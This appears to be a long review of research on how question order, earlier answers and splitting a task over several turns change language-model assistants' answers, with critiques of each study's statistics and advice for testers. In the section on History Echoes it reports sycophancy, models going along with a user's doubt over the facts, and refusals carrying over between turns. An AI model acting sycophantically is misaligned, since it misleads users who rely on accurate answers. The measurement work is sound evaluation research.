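A tester who used only one set of letters could have found either a very large order effect for Blair and Brown or almost none. For four of the 13 pairs, swapping the letters changed whether q was within 2 points of zero, the limit Kang set in advance for satisfying the QQ equality. For the US politicians, q was large with both sets of letters but had opposite signs, so the average of +18 describes neither.

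Kang checked the readings for two question pairs by sampling 200 pairs of answers in each order, and the samples agreed with the readings. A basic measurement error is therefore unlikely, but the pilot can't show whether language models in general satisfy the QQ equality, because it covers one small model that had to answer in one letter or word without reasoning.

Saturation makes testing easier because, when an assistant gives nearly the same answer every time it gets the questions in one order, a few runs are enough to notice that reversing them changes the answer.

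### Changing only the first answer

Researchers can also insert answers to measure carryover on its own. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote six yes-or-no questions for each of 120 subjects, including chess, tomatoes, penguins and lawyers. Pairing the questions on each subject in both orders gave 3,600 ordered pairs. Each pair had two versions, one with "Yes" inserted as the model's first answer and one with "No", so the versions differed by a single token. Armstrong ran them on 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

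The influence of the first answer is

κ = L(second "yes" after "Yes") − L(second "yes" after "No")

where L is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, a change in probability from 0.5 to 0.99 is as large as one from 0.999 to 0.99999. Log-odds can therefore reveal an influence on near-certain answers, but a user would rarely see any difference. About two-thirds of the test cases with chat-trained models were of this kind, because the model was at least 99% certain of its second answer when asked that question alone. In terms of probability, changing the first answer moved the second by an average of 6 to 22 points in 21 of the models. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 71 points.

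The first answer didn't always push the second in the same direction. After a "Yes", Qwen3-0.6B became more likely to say "yes" again in every pair. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did so in only 12% of pairs, the lowest share of all 22 models. Kang used this model, so the pilot may have tested an unusual one. A push in the opposite direction can be reasonable. For instance, a model that has just called chess a sport has some reason to deny that chess is mainly a hobby. Armstrong did not separate reasonable influences from unreasonable ones.

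The share was 12% when the system prompt instructed the model to answer as a random adult in an opinion survey, and 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. A tester who replaces a company's system prompt with a simpler one may therefore measure an effect that is reversed in the real product.

Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Armstrong subtracted the list for an inserted "No" from the list for an inserted "Yes" and averaged the differences over many questions to get a *direction*, a pattern of changes in those numbers. Armstrong then held the model's state constant along this direction across a range of layers. In every model, at most 17% of the first answer's influence remained, compared with at least 75% when Armstrong used a random direction.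 Armstrong chose the direction using half of the subjects and tested it on the other half, so it isn't specific to the subjects used to choose it.

This is strong evidence that the models carry a "yes" or "no" forward in much the same way whatever the question. But the direction represents more than the earlier answer, since removing it also changed answers to questions asked on their own. Even a gentler version of the method changed 40% of those answers in Qwen3-1.7B and 34% in Qwen3-4B.

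A large κ doesn't guarantee a large order effect either. Suppose a model says "yes" to the second question 90% of the time after a "Yes" to the first and 40% after a "No", but answers "No" to the first only 1% of the time. This 50-point difference changes the overall share of "yes" answers to the second question by only half a point.

### Pronouns that belong to someone else

Irrelevant text can also affect a model's choice of pronoun. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to choose "he" or "she" for sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair." In some versions, an earlier sentence used "her" or "his" for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic's gender. In most of the models, this pronoun predicted the choice better than gender stereotypes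 or any other feature the researchers measured.

They also tested whether the influence went beyond a shift in each separate answer. If every respondent in one half of the Gallup poll were paired with someone in the other half so that as many answers as possible matched, the answers about Clinton would need to differ in only 7% of the pairs, and those about Gore in only 8%. Whether a person's two answers agree can change only if at least one of them changes, so these shifts alone could make q at most 15 points in either direction, the sum of the two order effects. If q is larger than that sum, shifts in the separate answers can't fully explain it. Kang found no pair of questions that clearly exceeded this limit and two that were too close to call.

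Kumar and colleagues applied the test to 180 pairs of sentences. They put one sentence first, with its pronoun filled in, and then did the same with the other. They report that 19% of the pairs exceeded the limit for Qwen 2.5 7B and 52% for Phi-4, with the other three models in between.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The researchers count one pronoun as +1 and the other as −1, and the formula in their appendix multiplies the averages for the two sentences, as though the two choices were independent. If the averages are a and b in one order and c and d in the other, then

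|ab − cd| = |b(a − c) + c(b − d)| ≤ |a − c| + |b − d|

because none of the averages can be larger than 1 or smaller than −1. Taken literally, the formula could never find a pair that passes the limit. The reported figures must come from a different calculation, which readers would have to look for in the researchers' code.

The order of the options mattered too. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs passed with the masculine pronoun listed first, but only 3% with the feminine one first. The models may also have misunderstood the sentences. When the researchers asked which of the two people the blank referred to, the models were right 45% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If a model links the blank to the customer, repeating the customer's pronoun is reasonable. The study had no human participants, and all its sentences were in a single prompt rather than separate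 turns.

### A housing survey with people and models

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* The 843 Americans in their human data had answered eight questions about an affordable-housing project an eighth of a mile from their home and the same eight about a project 2 miles away, in random order. Eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each completed the survey about 720 times, playing people with different party loyalties and housing situations.

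People supported the nearby project less than the distant one, by 0.47 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Distance seemed to make almost no difference to Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, which favoured the nearby project by an average of only 0.03 points. But that difference changed by 0.90 points between the two question orders. Since the model completed the survey equally often in each order, its answers must have favoured the nearby project by about 0.48 points in one and the distant project by about 0.42 in the other.

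The study's main measure was how much more homeowners than renters objected to having the project nearby. This gap changed clearly with question order in four of the eight models. On the same scale, it changed by 0.37 points for both Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, 0.16 for Mistral 7B and 0.10 for Gemma 3 12B. For people it changed by 0.04, which could easily have been chance.

Order may affect people too. The margin of error for people was about 0.2 points either way, so their true shift could be as large as Mistral's or Gemma's. The models' answers also varied far less than people's, which makes a small shift easier to distinguish from chance in the models. Cai and colleagues did not compare the shifts directly, and say their results can't establish that any model was more sensitive to order than people.

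### Larger models and models that reason

All four studies used open models that answered without reasoning first, and most of these models were much smaller than those behind current commercial assistants. Armstrong's results don't suggest that size alone solves the problem. The average effect of the first answer fell from 17 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 6 in the 70B version, but rose from 9 points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 12 in the 72B version.

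Results from immediate answers may not apply to the same model when it writes something before answering. When Cai and colleagues asked for a brief explanation before each choice, 21% of Qwen 2.5 14B's choices and 35% of Gemma 3 12B's differed from their immediate answers. Run-to-run variation probably explains little of this, because only 4% and 1% differed when the explanation came after the choice. Phi-4's figures were closer, with 30% differing when it explained first and 21% when it explained afterwards. The researchers did not test whether explaining first changed the size of the question-order effect.

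There is less evidence about commercial models. GPT-5 mini's lean towards certain options shows that the problem isn't limited to open models, but that result concerns the order of options, not questions. *CAPE* did test the order of questions, using a personality questionnaire. The two models whose profiles shifted were most affected when all the questions about one trait came together, so a tester looking for order effects should try grouping related questions.

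The methods carry over to commercial assistants better than the numerical results do. If a company doesn't reveal token probabilities, the tester can estimate them from repeated runs. With 100 runs, the margin of error on a probability is at most about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect effects as large as many of those in Kang's pilot. These runs should use the product's system prompt and reasoning setting. The assistant should also answer in ordinary sentences if that is how customers will use it, since answering with the letters A and B can change the result.

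## Reordering the facts and spreading a task over several turns

When a request depends on several facts, the user can give them in a different order or put them all in one message instead of several. If the travel customer sends her budget and her destination in separate messages and the tester swaps them, only the order changes. If the tester combines them into one message, the assistant replies fewer times before it has everything it needs. A tester who makes both changes at once can't tell which one affected the assistant's behaviour.

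### Shuffling the findings in medical cases

Medical cases suit the first kind of test because doctors learn the facts gradually and each published case has a known diagnosis. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,050 cases, one finding at a time. Each case had ten possible diagnoses and an average of about 26 findings. After each finding, the model had to either wait or submit a final diagnosis. A model still waiting after the last finding failed the case.

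The researchers also marked a decisive finding in each case, the first finding that, combined with the earlier ones, ruled out the nine wrong diagnoses. Three models from different companies chose it independently, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. On average, it was the 21st finding. The researchers then shuffled the findings before it in up to four ways and left the rest in place. Once the decisive finding arrives, the model being tested has the same information in every version of the case.

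Shuffling changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. An outcome counted as changed if the model submitted different diagnoses in the two orders, or submitted a diagnosis in only one of them.

These figures mix the effect of order with the effect of seeing different facts, because models often submitted a diagnosis before the decisive finding. Qwen3-8B did so in 99.1% of cases, and Kimi K2.5, which did so least often, in 15.8%. A model that submits after eight findings has usually seen a different set of eight in each order, so its two diagnoses are based on different facts.

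A fairer comparison uses only the pairs in which, in both orders, the model was still waiting when the decisive finding arrived. The table shows the results for these pairs, leaving out Qwen3-8B, which had only seven such cases. The last column instead covers all 1,050 cases in their original order and shows the share in which the model never submitted a diagnosis.

| Model | Cases compared | Outcome changed (95% interval) | Never submitted |
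|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 780 | 20.6% (18.4–22.9) | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 832 | 18.8% (16.6–21.1) | 34% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 807 | 18.3% (16.0–20.6) | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 635 | 15.4% (13.1–17.9) | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 545 | 13.8% (11.3–16.6) | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 420 | 13.2% (10.3–16.3) | 9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 353 | 13.1% (9.9–16.4) | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76 | 6.2% (1.6–11.8) | 1% |

The models rank the same in the last two columns. This suggests that in many of the changed outcomes, a model submitted a diagnosis with one order of the facts and waited until the end with the other, rather than naming two different diseases. Feng and colleagues don't report the two kinds of change separately.

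The models' probabilities for the ten diagnoses support the same conclusion. The researchers read these probabilities when the decisive finding arrived and compared the two orders using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and about 0.69 for completely different ones. The average divergences were only 0.009 to 0.044, so complete reversals must have been rare. The most likely diagnosis could still have changed when two were close. For example, if two diagnoses have probabilities of 55% and 45% in one order and 45% and 55% in the other, the divergence is only 0.005.

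A model's earlier decisions to wait may also make it keep waiting. In a separate test on 200 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash never submitted in 39.5% of them when its history contained all its earlier actions. This fell to 1.0% when the history contained only its last two actions, along with every finding so far.

### The missing control

Feng and colleagues did not report running the same order twice, so readers can't subtract run-to-run variation from their results. The nearest substitute is a test in which they added text with no new medical information to a case, by repeating a finding, paraphrasing one, or inserting an irrelevant sentence such as a remark about the weather. They then counted how often the outcome differed from the original case's.

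These additions give a rough upper limit on run-to-run variation because, by the earlier formula, the expected flip rate between two scripts is never lower than the average of the rates within them. If the flip rate after shuffling is above this limit, the excess is probably due to the shuffling.

| Model | Flips after a harmless addition | Flips after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.3–9.7% | 37.4% |
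| Qwen3-32B | 11.9–13.3% | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.6–31.5% | 44.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.7–21.6% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.0–31.7% | 33.0% |

For four of the models, shuffling produced at least 10 points more flips than any of the additions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the difference was so small that run-to-run variation might explain nearly all of its flips. Both columns include early submissions, so the extra flips don't show how much order alone affects a model that has all the facts.

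These rates can't safely be subtracted from those in the previous table. Kimi K2.6 submitted early in 17.0% of cases in the main experiment but 49.6% in this one, apparently under the same rules, and the study doesn't explain why.

The order results come from models with reasoning switched off. Reasoning made answers steadier when Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text to single questions, but here it made models more likely to submit a diagnosis too early. With reasoning on, seven models submitted before the decisive finding in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. The accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B's submitted diagnoses fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. At most 51 conversations per model reached the decisive finding, so few that the fairer comparison would be impractical.

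The software around a model can greatly reduce order effects. Feng and colleagues wrote a program that looks up how similar diseases differ, then has the model check a proposed diagnosis against the findings before submitting it. With this program, shuffling changed the outcome in only 0.9% to 4.5% of cases for the five models in the table. Accuracy rose for all five, including from 34.2% to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. A company that tests only the model, without its surrounding software, could therefore greatly overestimate the order effects in its product.

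### Moving a laboratory result

Shuffling all the facts shows that order matters, but not which fact made the difference. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread each of 249 exam questions that included laboratory results over ten turns. They moved only the laboratory result, placing it at turn 2, 5 or 10, and kept the other facts in order. The models saw the question and the possible answers first, with an instruction not to answer until they had enough information. Unlike in Feng and colleagues' test, the models could change their answer later.

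GPT-5 mini gave its first answer immediately after the laboratory result in 75.0% of cases when the result came early, 13.9% when it came in the middle, and 8.3% when it came last. Fang and colleagues conclude that laboratory results lure models into answering. These percentages match 27, 5 and 3 out of 36 cases, so they appear to come from a small part of the data.

The comparison is also biased towards their conclusion. In nine-turn cases, GPT-5 mini gave its first answer at turn 3.7 on average. It had usually answered before turn 10, so a laboratory result there could rarely prompt a first answer. A better test of whether the laboratory result prompts the model to answer would compare how often it first answers at turn 2 when that turn contains the result and when it contains something else.

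Moving the result had much less effect on accuracy. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers when the result came early, in the middle and late.

| Model | First answer | Final answer | Answer when the question came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.8 / 77.6 / 77.1 | 95.1 / 94.3 / 96.8 | 96.3 / 95.9 / 95.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 / 75.6 / 69.1 | 80.9 / 78.5 / 71.1 | 93.5 / 90.2 / 92.4 |
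| MedGemma-27B | 58.2 / 61.9 / 59.0 | 64.7 / 66.7 / 64.7 | 77.1 / 77.5 / 79.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.2 / 49.8 / 50.2 | 58.2 / 56.2 / 53.4 | 59.0 / 59.4 / 58.6 |

The largest change was in Claude Sonnet 4.6's final answers, which were about 10 points less accurate when the laboratory result came late than when it came early. Part of this drop may be because the model gave no final answer more often, in 12.9% of cases rather than 7.2%.

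Fang and colleagues nevertheless recommend saving important findings for later turns, and say this prevents a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3%. The figure appears to be the difference between 92.4% and 69.1% in the row for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The laboratory result came late in both conditions. They differed in whether the question came first or last, so the figure isn't evidence about where to put the laboratory result.

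Steady averages may again hide changes in particular cases. As the laboratory result moved from early to late, the accuracy of GPT-5 mini's first answers rose from 55% to 91% on skin diseases but fell from 65% to 48% in obstetrics and gynaecology. Judging by the percentages, these groups had only 11 and 23 cases respectively, too few to tell whether the changes are real. Running each order several times and calculating a flip rate for each case would show whether they are.

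### Asking the question first or last

The position of the question made a much bigger difference. The next table covers 600 exam questions from MedQA, the largest set in the study. In the first condition, the model received the whole case in one message.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first, first answer | Question first, final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
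| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

First answers were worse because the models answered before they had all the facts. Across all question sets, Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, answered before it received any facts about the patient in 99.9% of cases, compared with 5.9% for GPT-5 mini. On MedQA, GPT-5 mini later changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%, so its final accuracy was almost the same whether the question came first or last.

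Med42-70B corrected itself less completely and ended up 11 points lower when the question came first than when it came last. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6's final answers excludes the 21.7% of cases in which it never gave a final answer, so its accuracy with the question first looks better than it was.

This nearly isolates the effect of order, but the system prompt also changed. When the question came last, the prompt told the model to wait after any message that contained only clinical information. When the question came first, the prompt let the model decide whether it had enough information. Some of Med42-70B's 11-point difference may be due to this change in the prompt. Using the same system prompt for both positions would rule this out.

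Early answers did more harm in Feng and colleagues' test because the models couldn't take them back. When the researchers blocked every submission before the decisive finding and then let the model continue normally, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points. If a customer mentions her mother's wheelchair at the fourth turn, an assistant that has only recommended a hotel can correct itself, but one that booked the hotel at the second turn may not be able to. A tester should therefore find out whether the product acts on early answers or only displays them.

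### Conversations in which order made little difference

Another 2026 study, *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues), found almost no effect of order on how assistants respond when users confide in them. A user simulator played 42 characters with different worries, each in three conversations. Its messages followed set sequences of four levels, ranging from ordinary facts about the character to emotional vulnerability. At the end of each sequence, the researchers added a test message at each level, and three language models judged each reply for 26 behaviours, such as showing empathy or accepting the user's view of events without question.

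With four models, four test messages and 26 behaviours, each comparison of two sequences has 416 parts. The researchers rearranged a sequence in which the messages became steadily more personal, keeping the average level, the deepest level and the position of the deepest message the same. This produced a statistically significant difference in only 5 of the 416 parts. Rearranging a sequence that became steadily less personal produced a significant difference in 1 part. Changing how deep the messages went and how many of them were deep produced significant differences in 85.

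This doesn't necessarily contradict the medical results, because the two studies measure different things. Feng and colleagues count every pair of conversations that ends differently, including pairs that differ by chance. Kwok and colleagues average each behaviour over a character's three conversations and test whether it shifts consistently in one direction across the 42 characters. Chance differences between single conversations add to Feng and colleagues' rates but tend to cancel out in Kwok and colleagues' averages. An order effect that made the assistant more accepting of some characters and less accepting of others would do the same.

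The study could also have missed some small effects, since it had only 42 characters and a strict correction for the many tests. But the same methods found 85 differences when depth and exposure changed together, so they would probably have found order effects of similar size and consistency.

The kind of rearrangement also matters. These two comparisons deliberately kept the most personal message in the same position, so they couldn't show what happens when the most important message moves. The researchers moved it in a separate comparison and found differences in only 8 of 375 parts. The simulator also wrote new messages for each conversation, so the study reordered levels of intimacy rather than identical messages and didn't test for an order effect in the strict sense.

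Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. In the diagnosis test, a slight change in a model's readiness to answer can end the conversation and determine the outcome. Nothing comparable happens when judges rate the tone of a reply. Calculating both measures for both tasks, with reruns of each order, would be a good way to check these explanations.

Kwok and colleagues found that a very personal stretch of conversation can keep affecting a model's behaviour after the user returns to ordinary topics. Just after the return, 38 combinations of model and behaviour differed from those in a conversation that had stayed ordinary. After four more ordinary turns, 30 of these differences remained, and the median effect was 58% of its original size. In one example, a user who had mentioned panic attacks later said they needed to find the instructions for a project, and GPT-5.6 Sol advised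 them to stop if the search brought on another attack.

### One message or several

The second design keeps the facts the same and changes how many arrive at once. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks and cut each into pieces. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. After melting, he gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. The first piece asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The others say that he is fighting his sister, makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes.

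In the *sharded* condition, GPT-4o mini simulates the user. It has all the pieces, reveals at most one per turn, and rewords it to fit the conversation. The first piece always contains the overall request, and GPT-4o mini chooses the order of the rest. Each time the model under test attempts a full answer, a program scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or when no pieces remain.

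The researchers compared this with four other conditions. The scores below are averages out of 100 on four of the study's six tasks.

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | At most one new piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
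| Recap | The sharded conversation, then a message repeating every piece | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The concatenated condition checks whether cutting up the task lost information or made it harder to understand. Scores barely fell, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the sharded result. Recap and snowball test whether repeating what the user has already said helps. Both did, though recap isn't practical in a real product because the assistant doesn't know which message will be the user's last.

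The recap and concatenated conditions both put every piece in a single message, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the recap condition, where that message followed a sharded conversation. The earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts, probably caused most of this drop.

Across 15 models and all six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower in the sharded condition than in the full one. This is a relative drop, so a score of 90 would become about 55. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on writing code, from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, cutting a task into just two pieces made performance much less reliable, and using up to eight made little further difference.

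All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% may not apply to current assistants. In the study, the stronger models lost about as much as the weaker ones. The average drop was 35.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.5% for the much less capable Llama 3.1 8B. A buyer therefore can't assume that an assistant that scores well on complete requests will lose less when customers give the details gradually.

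### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times in each condition, so they could also measure how much the results varied. They define a model's *aptitude* on a task as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its *unreliability* as the 90th percentile minus the 10th:

A = P₉₀

U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

Averaged over all the tasks, aptitude was 16% lower and unreliability 112% higher in the sharded condition than in the full one. In the sharded condition, a model's good and bad runs of the same task were about 50 points apart. The researchers conclude that the models can still do the tasks, but much less reliably.

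Aptitude and unreliability are harder to separate than this suggests. Four of the six tasks are scored only as right (100) or wrong (0). If a model gets two to eight of its ten runs right on one of these tasks, its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th is 0, so both its aptitude and its unreliability are 100. A lower average can then look entirely like a loss of reliability. If a model's chance of success fell from 95% to 65% on every task, with each run independent, its average unreliability would rise from about 12 to about 92, while its aptitude would stay close to 100. For tasks of this kind, the success rate on each task, with a margin of error, is a clearer measure.

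Unlike the full runs, the sharded runs can also vary because the simulator may choose a different order or wording each time, and this variation counts towards the model's unreliability. Even with the temperature at 0 for both the simulator and the model, GPT-4o's unreliability stayed at around 30 points. Some of it could be an order effect, but nobody can tell how much without knowing the order of the pieces in each run.

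### Shuffling the pieces

Sharding alone can't show whether order matters, because the full and sharded conditions differ in the number of messages, the wording, the length of the history and the number of chances to answer early. The simulator may also change the order.

Two findings suggest that order contributes to the drop. Laban and Hayashi found that the models relied too heavily on the first and last turns and neglected those in the middle. Fang and colleagues also spread their cases over several turns, but when the question came last, average accuracy was only about 4% lower than when the whole case came in one message. In the sharded condition, the request always comes first, so the model can start guessing immediately. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but the comparison suggests that spreading out the facts does less harm when the model doesn't yet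 know what the user wants.

A tester can measure the effect of order by shuffling the pieces of a task. In the snowball problem, the request and the remark about Jay's sister stay in the first two places. The other three pieces, which give his speed, his target and the melting, have six possible orders. The tester fixes the wording of every piece and writes two versions of each order, one with a single piece per turn and one with all the pieces in one message, for a total of 12 scripts. Every conversation continues to the last piece, and only the final answer counts, so the assistant gets no extra attempts in any order.

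The tester can also predict that the hardest of the six orders should be the two in which the melting comes last. In those two, the model knows Jay's speed and target before the last turn and may answer that he needs 3 hours, which it must then correct to 5. In the other four, either the speed or the target is missing until the last turn, so the model can't calculate an answer earlier without guessing. Suppose the success rates are as follows.

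| | Melting last | Other orders |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 95% | 95% |
| One piece per turn | 60% | 80% |

Spreading the pieces over several turns would then lower the score by 35 points when the melting comes last and by 15 points otherwise. Order would make a 20-point difference across turns and none within a single message. If the 20-point difference appeared in both rows, the order of the text would be the more likely cause, because the model can't answer early when it gets everything in one message.

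These invented figures also show how the order a simulator chooses can affect the result of an ordinary sharded test. The drop would be 35 points if the simulator always saved the melting for last, 15 if it never did, and about 22 if all six orders were equally common.

Judging a model takes more than one snowball problem, but running 12 scripts ten times each for 50 problems would take 6,000 conversations. A smaller version uses two orders per problem, one that invites an early wrong answer and one that doesn't. With both ways of presenting the pieces and ten runs of each script, 50 problems take 2,000 conversations. The tester should choose the two orders before seeing any results, and can then add a few random orders to check for effects they didn't predict.

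## Finding which earlier turn changed the outcome

When a test shows that order matters, the company has to find the turn responsible before it can fix the problem. Suppose the travel assistant often recommends an over-budget hotel when the customer names Lisbon before giving her limit. The cause could be the list of hotels in its first reply or something it wrote in its second. A tester can start with transcripts they already have, then rerun some conversations with one reply changed.

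### Checking whether a behaviour persists

The easiest check is to pick one behaviour, mark it present or absent in every reply, and count how often it appears after replies that had it and after replies that didn't. Suppose a travel agency has 50 conversations with seven replies each, and marks whether each reply suggests a hotel above the customer's limit. This gives 300 pairs of neighbouring replies, six from each conversation.

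| | Next reply over budget | Next reply within budget | Share over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an over-budget reply | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After a within-budget reply | 40 | 160 | 20% |

If the earlier reply did not help predict the next one, the two rows would have the same share, apart from chance. Here they differ by 40 percentage points. Researchers often report the table's *trace*, which is the probability of staying over budget plus the probability of staying within it. The trace here is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and it always equals 1 plus the gap between the rows. If each reply depends only on the one before, the gap shrinks to 16 points after two turns (0.4²) and about 6 after three.

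An over-budget reply can be more likely after another over-budget reply even when the first has no effect on the second. Suppose half the customers want Paris, where the assistant goes over budget in 70% of its replies, and half want a cheaper city, where it does so in 10%. When the two groups are combined, 62.5% of the replies that follow an over-budget reply are also over budget, compared with 25% of those that follow a reply within budget. The gap appears because customers who received an over-budget reply are more likely to be the ones who want Paris.

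This problem affects the largest use of the method. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) applied it to three open models in *Old Habits Die Hard*, as part of a framework called History Echoes. They tracked wrong answers to factual questions, refusals, and sycophancy, which here means going along with the user's doubt or confidence instead of the facts. For each model and dataset, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, choosing each question for its similarity to the one before.

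They also ran the test with the questions shuffled. A third version, run only on Llama 3.1 8B, compared answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour. The first two columns of figures show how often the behaviour occurred, in per cent, and the others show the gap in percentage points. The gaps come from the published traces, so rounding can make them differ by a point from the difference between the first two columns.

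| Behaviour and dataset | After the same behaviour | After its absence | Gap, similar questions | Gap, shuffled questions | Gap, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 74 | 62 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 44 | 32 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 90 | 33 | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 89 | 30 | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 55 | 23 | 33 | 12 | 20 |
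| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 25 | 11 | 14 | 6 | 13 |

The models gave a wrong answer 74% of the time after a wrong one (top row), but they also did so 62% of the time after a right one. Most of the 74% therefore reflects hard questions, rather than the strong carryover effect that Simhi and colleagues take it to be.

They conclude from the shuffled results that carryover weakens when the topic keeps changing. A simpler explanation is that a model treats similar questions similarly. If it refuses to help with one pyramid scheme, it will probably refuse to help with the next, whatever is in the history. The last column supports this, because the topics there were still coherent but the refusal gaps were small. The study's row labels for that test appear to be swapped, but correcting them doesn't change the gap. The evidence for sycophancy is better, since much more of the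 gap remained when the question stayed the same.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had gaps of 23 and 40 points when the user doubted a right answer, and gaps between −1 and 14 points on the three other datasets. These conversations also had similar questions in a row. A tester using a transition table should randomize the question order and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole conversations.

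### Replacing all the earlier replies

A transition table can't establish a cause, because the tester hasn't changed anything. *Replay* means changing something in a recorded conversation's history, then running the conversation again with the same user messages. Li and colleagues did this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, using sharded conversations, in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. They replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", then had the model write the last one again.

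Neutral replies raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041) across 2,973 conversations. The models had scored 0.14 to 0.22 lower when they got the task in pieces (the sharded condition) than when they got it all at once, so neutral replies recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks but fell by 0.133 on writing code. Four of the models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149. The study doesn't explain why the tasks differ. An earlier attempt at a program may be a useful draft, whereas a function call based on a guess may only mislead the model.

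On tasks marked right or wrong, replacing the turn changed 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Li and colleagues report no replays with the history unchanged, so some of these changes may be run-to-run variation. Such variation should add about equally to both counts, because two runs from the same history are as likely to go from failure to success as from success to failure. It could account for many of the 303 new successes but is unlikely to explain why they outnumber the 195 new failures by so much.

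Shorter histories don't seem to be the main reason for the improvement either. On 264 conversations, replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original length raised it by 0.068. The 95% interval for the difference between these two gains runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so shortening could still account for up to about half of the improvement.

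Huang and colleagues tried a different filler. They took 96 of the GPT-5.2 replies flagged for wrongly reusing earlier material and replaced the replies before them with random Wikipedia passages or code of the same length. The fault disappeared in all 96. But GPT-5.2 could hardly reuse material that was no longer there, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The filler itself also affected GPT-5.2, which in one conversation apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

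### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues used a method they called Turn Surgery to find out which reply matters. They replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and had the model write all its later replies again in response to the recorded user messages. They repeated this for every reply except the last.

They applied it to 237 conversations that had gone wrong. For tasks marked right or wrong, this meant the model had succeeded when it got the whole task at once but failed in the sharded conversation. For other tasks, it meant the model's score had dropped by at least 0.10. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, and the average score rose by 0.148.

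With each conversation weighted equally, replacing a single reply changed nothing in 57.6% of cases, helped in 31.5% and did harm in 10.8%. A reply's closeness to the end of the conversation had almost no relation to its effect (rank correlation −0.005), so a tester can't find the responsible turn just by looking at the most recent ones.

The choice of conversations makes the results look better than they may be. In the 157 conversations marked right or wrong, the original score was 0, so a replacement could only raise it or leave it unchanged. Any variation between runs would count as an improvement. Each conversation also gave the researchers about six chances to find one. If an unedited rerun succeeded 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in six tries would be

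1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

Li and colleagues found at least one successful replacement in 48.4% of the 157 conversations. Chance alone could produce this result if unedited reruns of these conversations succeeded at even a fairly low rate. Nobody knows the actual rate, so this doesn't prove that the result is chance.

*CausalFlow* (2026) generates several corrections for each step of a failed task and counts the step as responsible if at least one leads to success. With five corrections, each with the same 10% chance of succeeding by luck, 41% of irrelevant steps would be counted as responsible.

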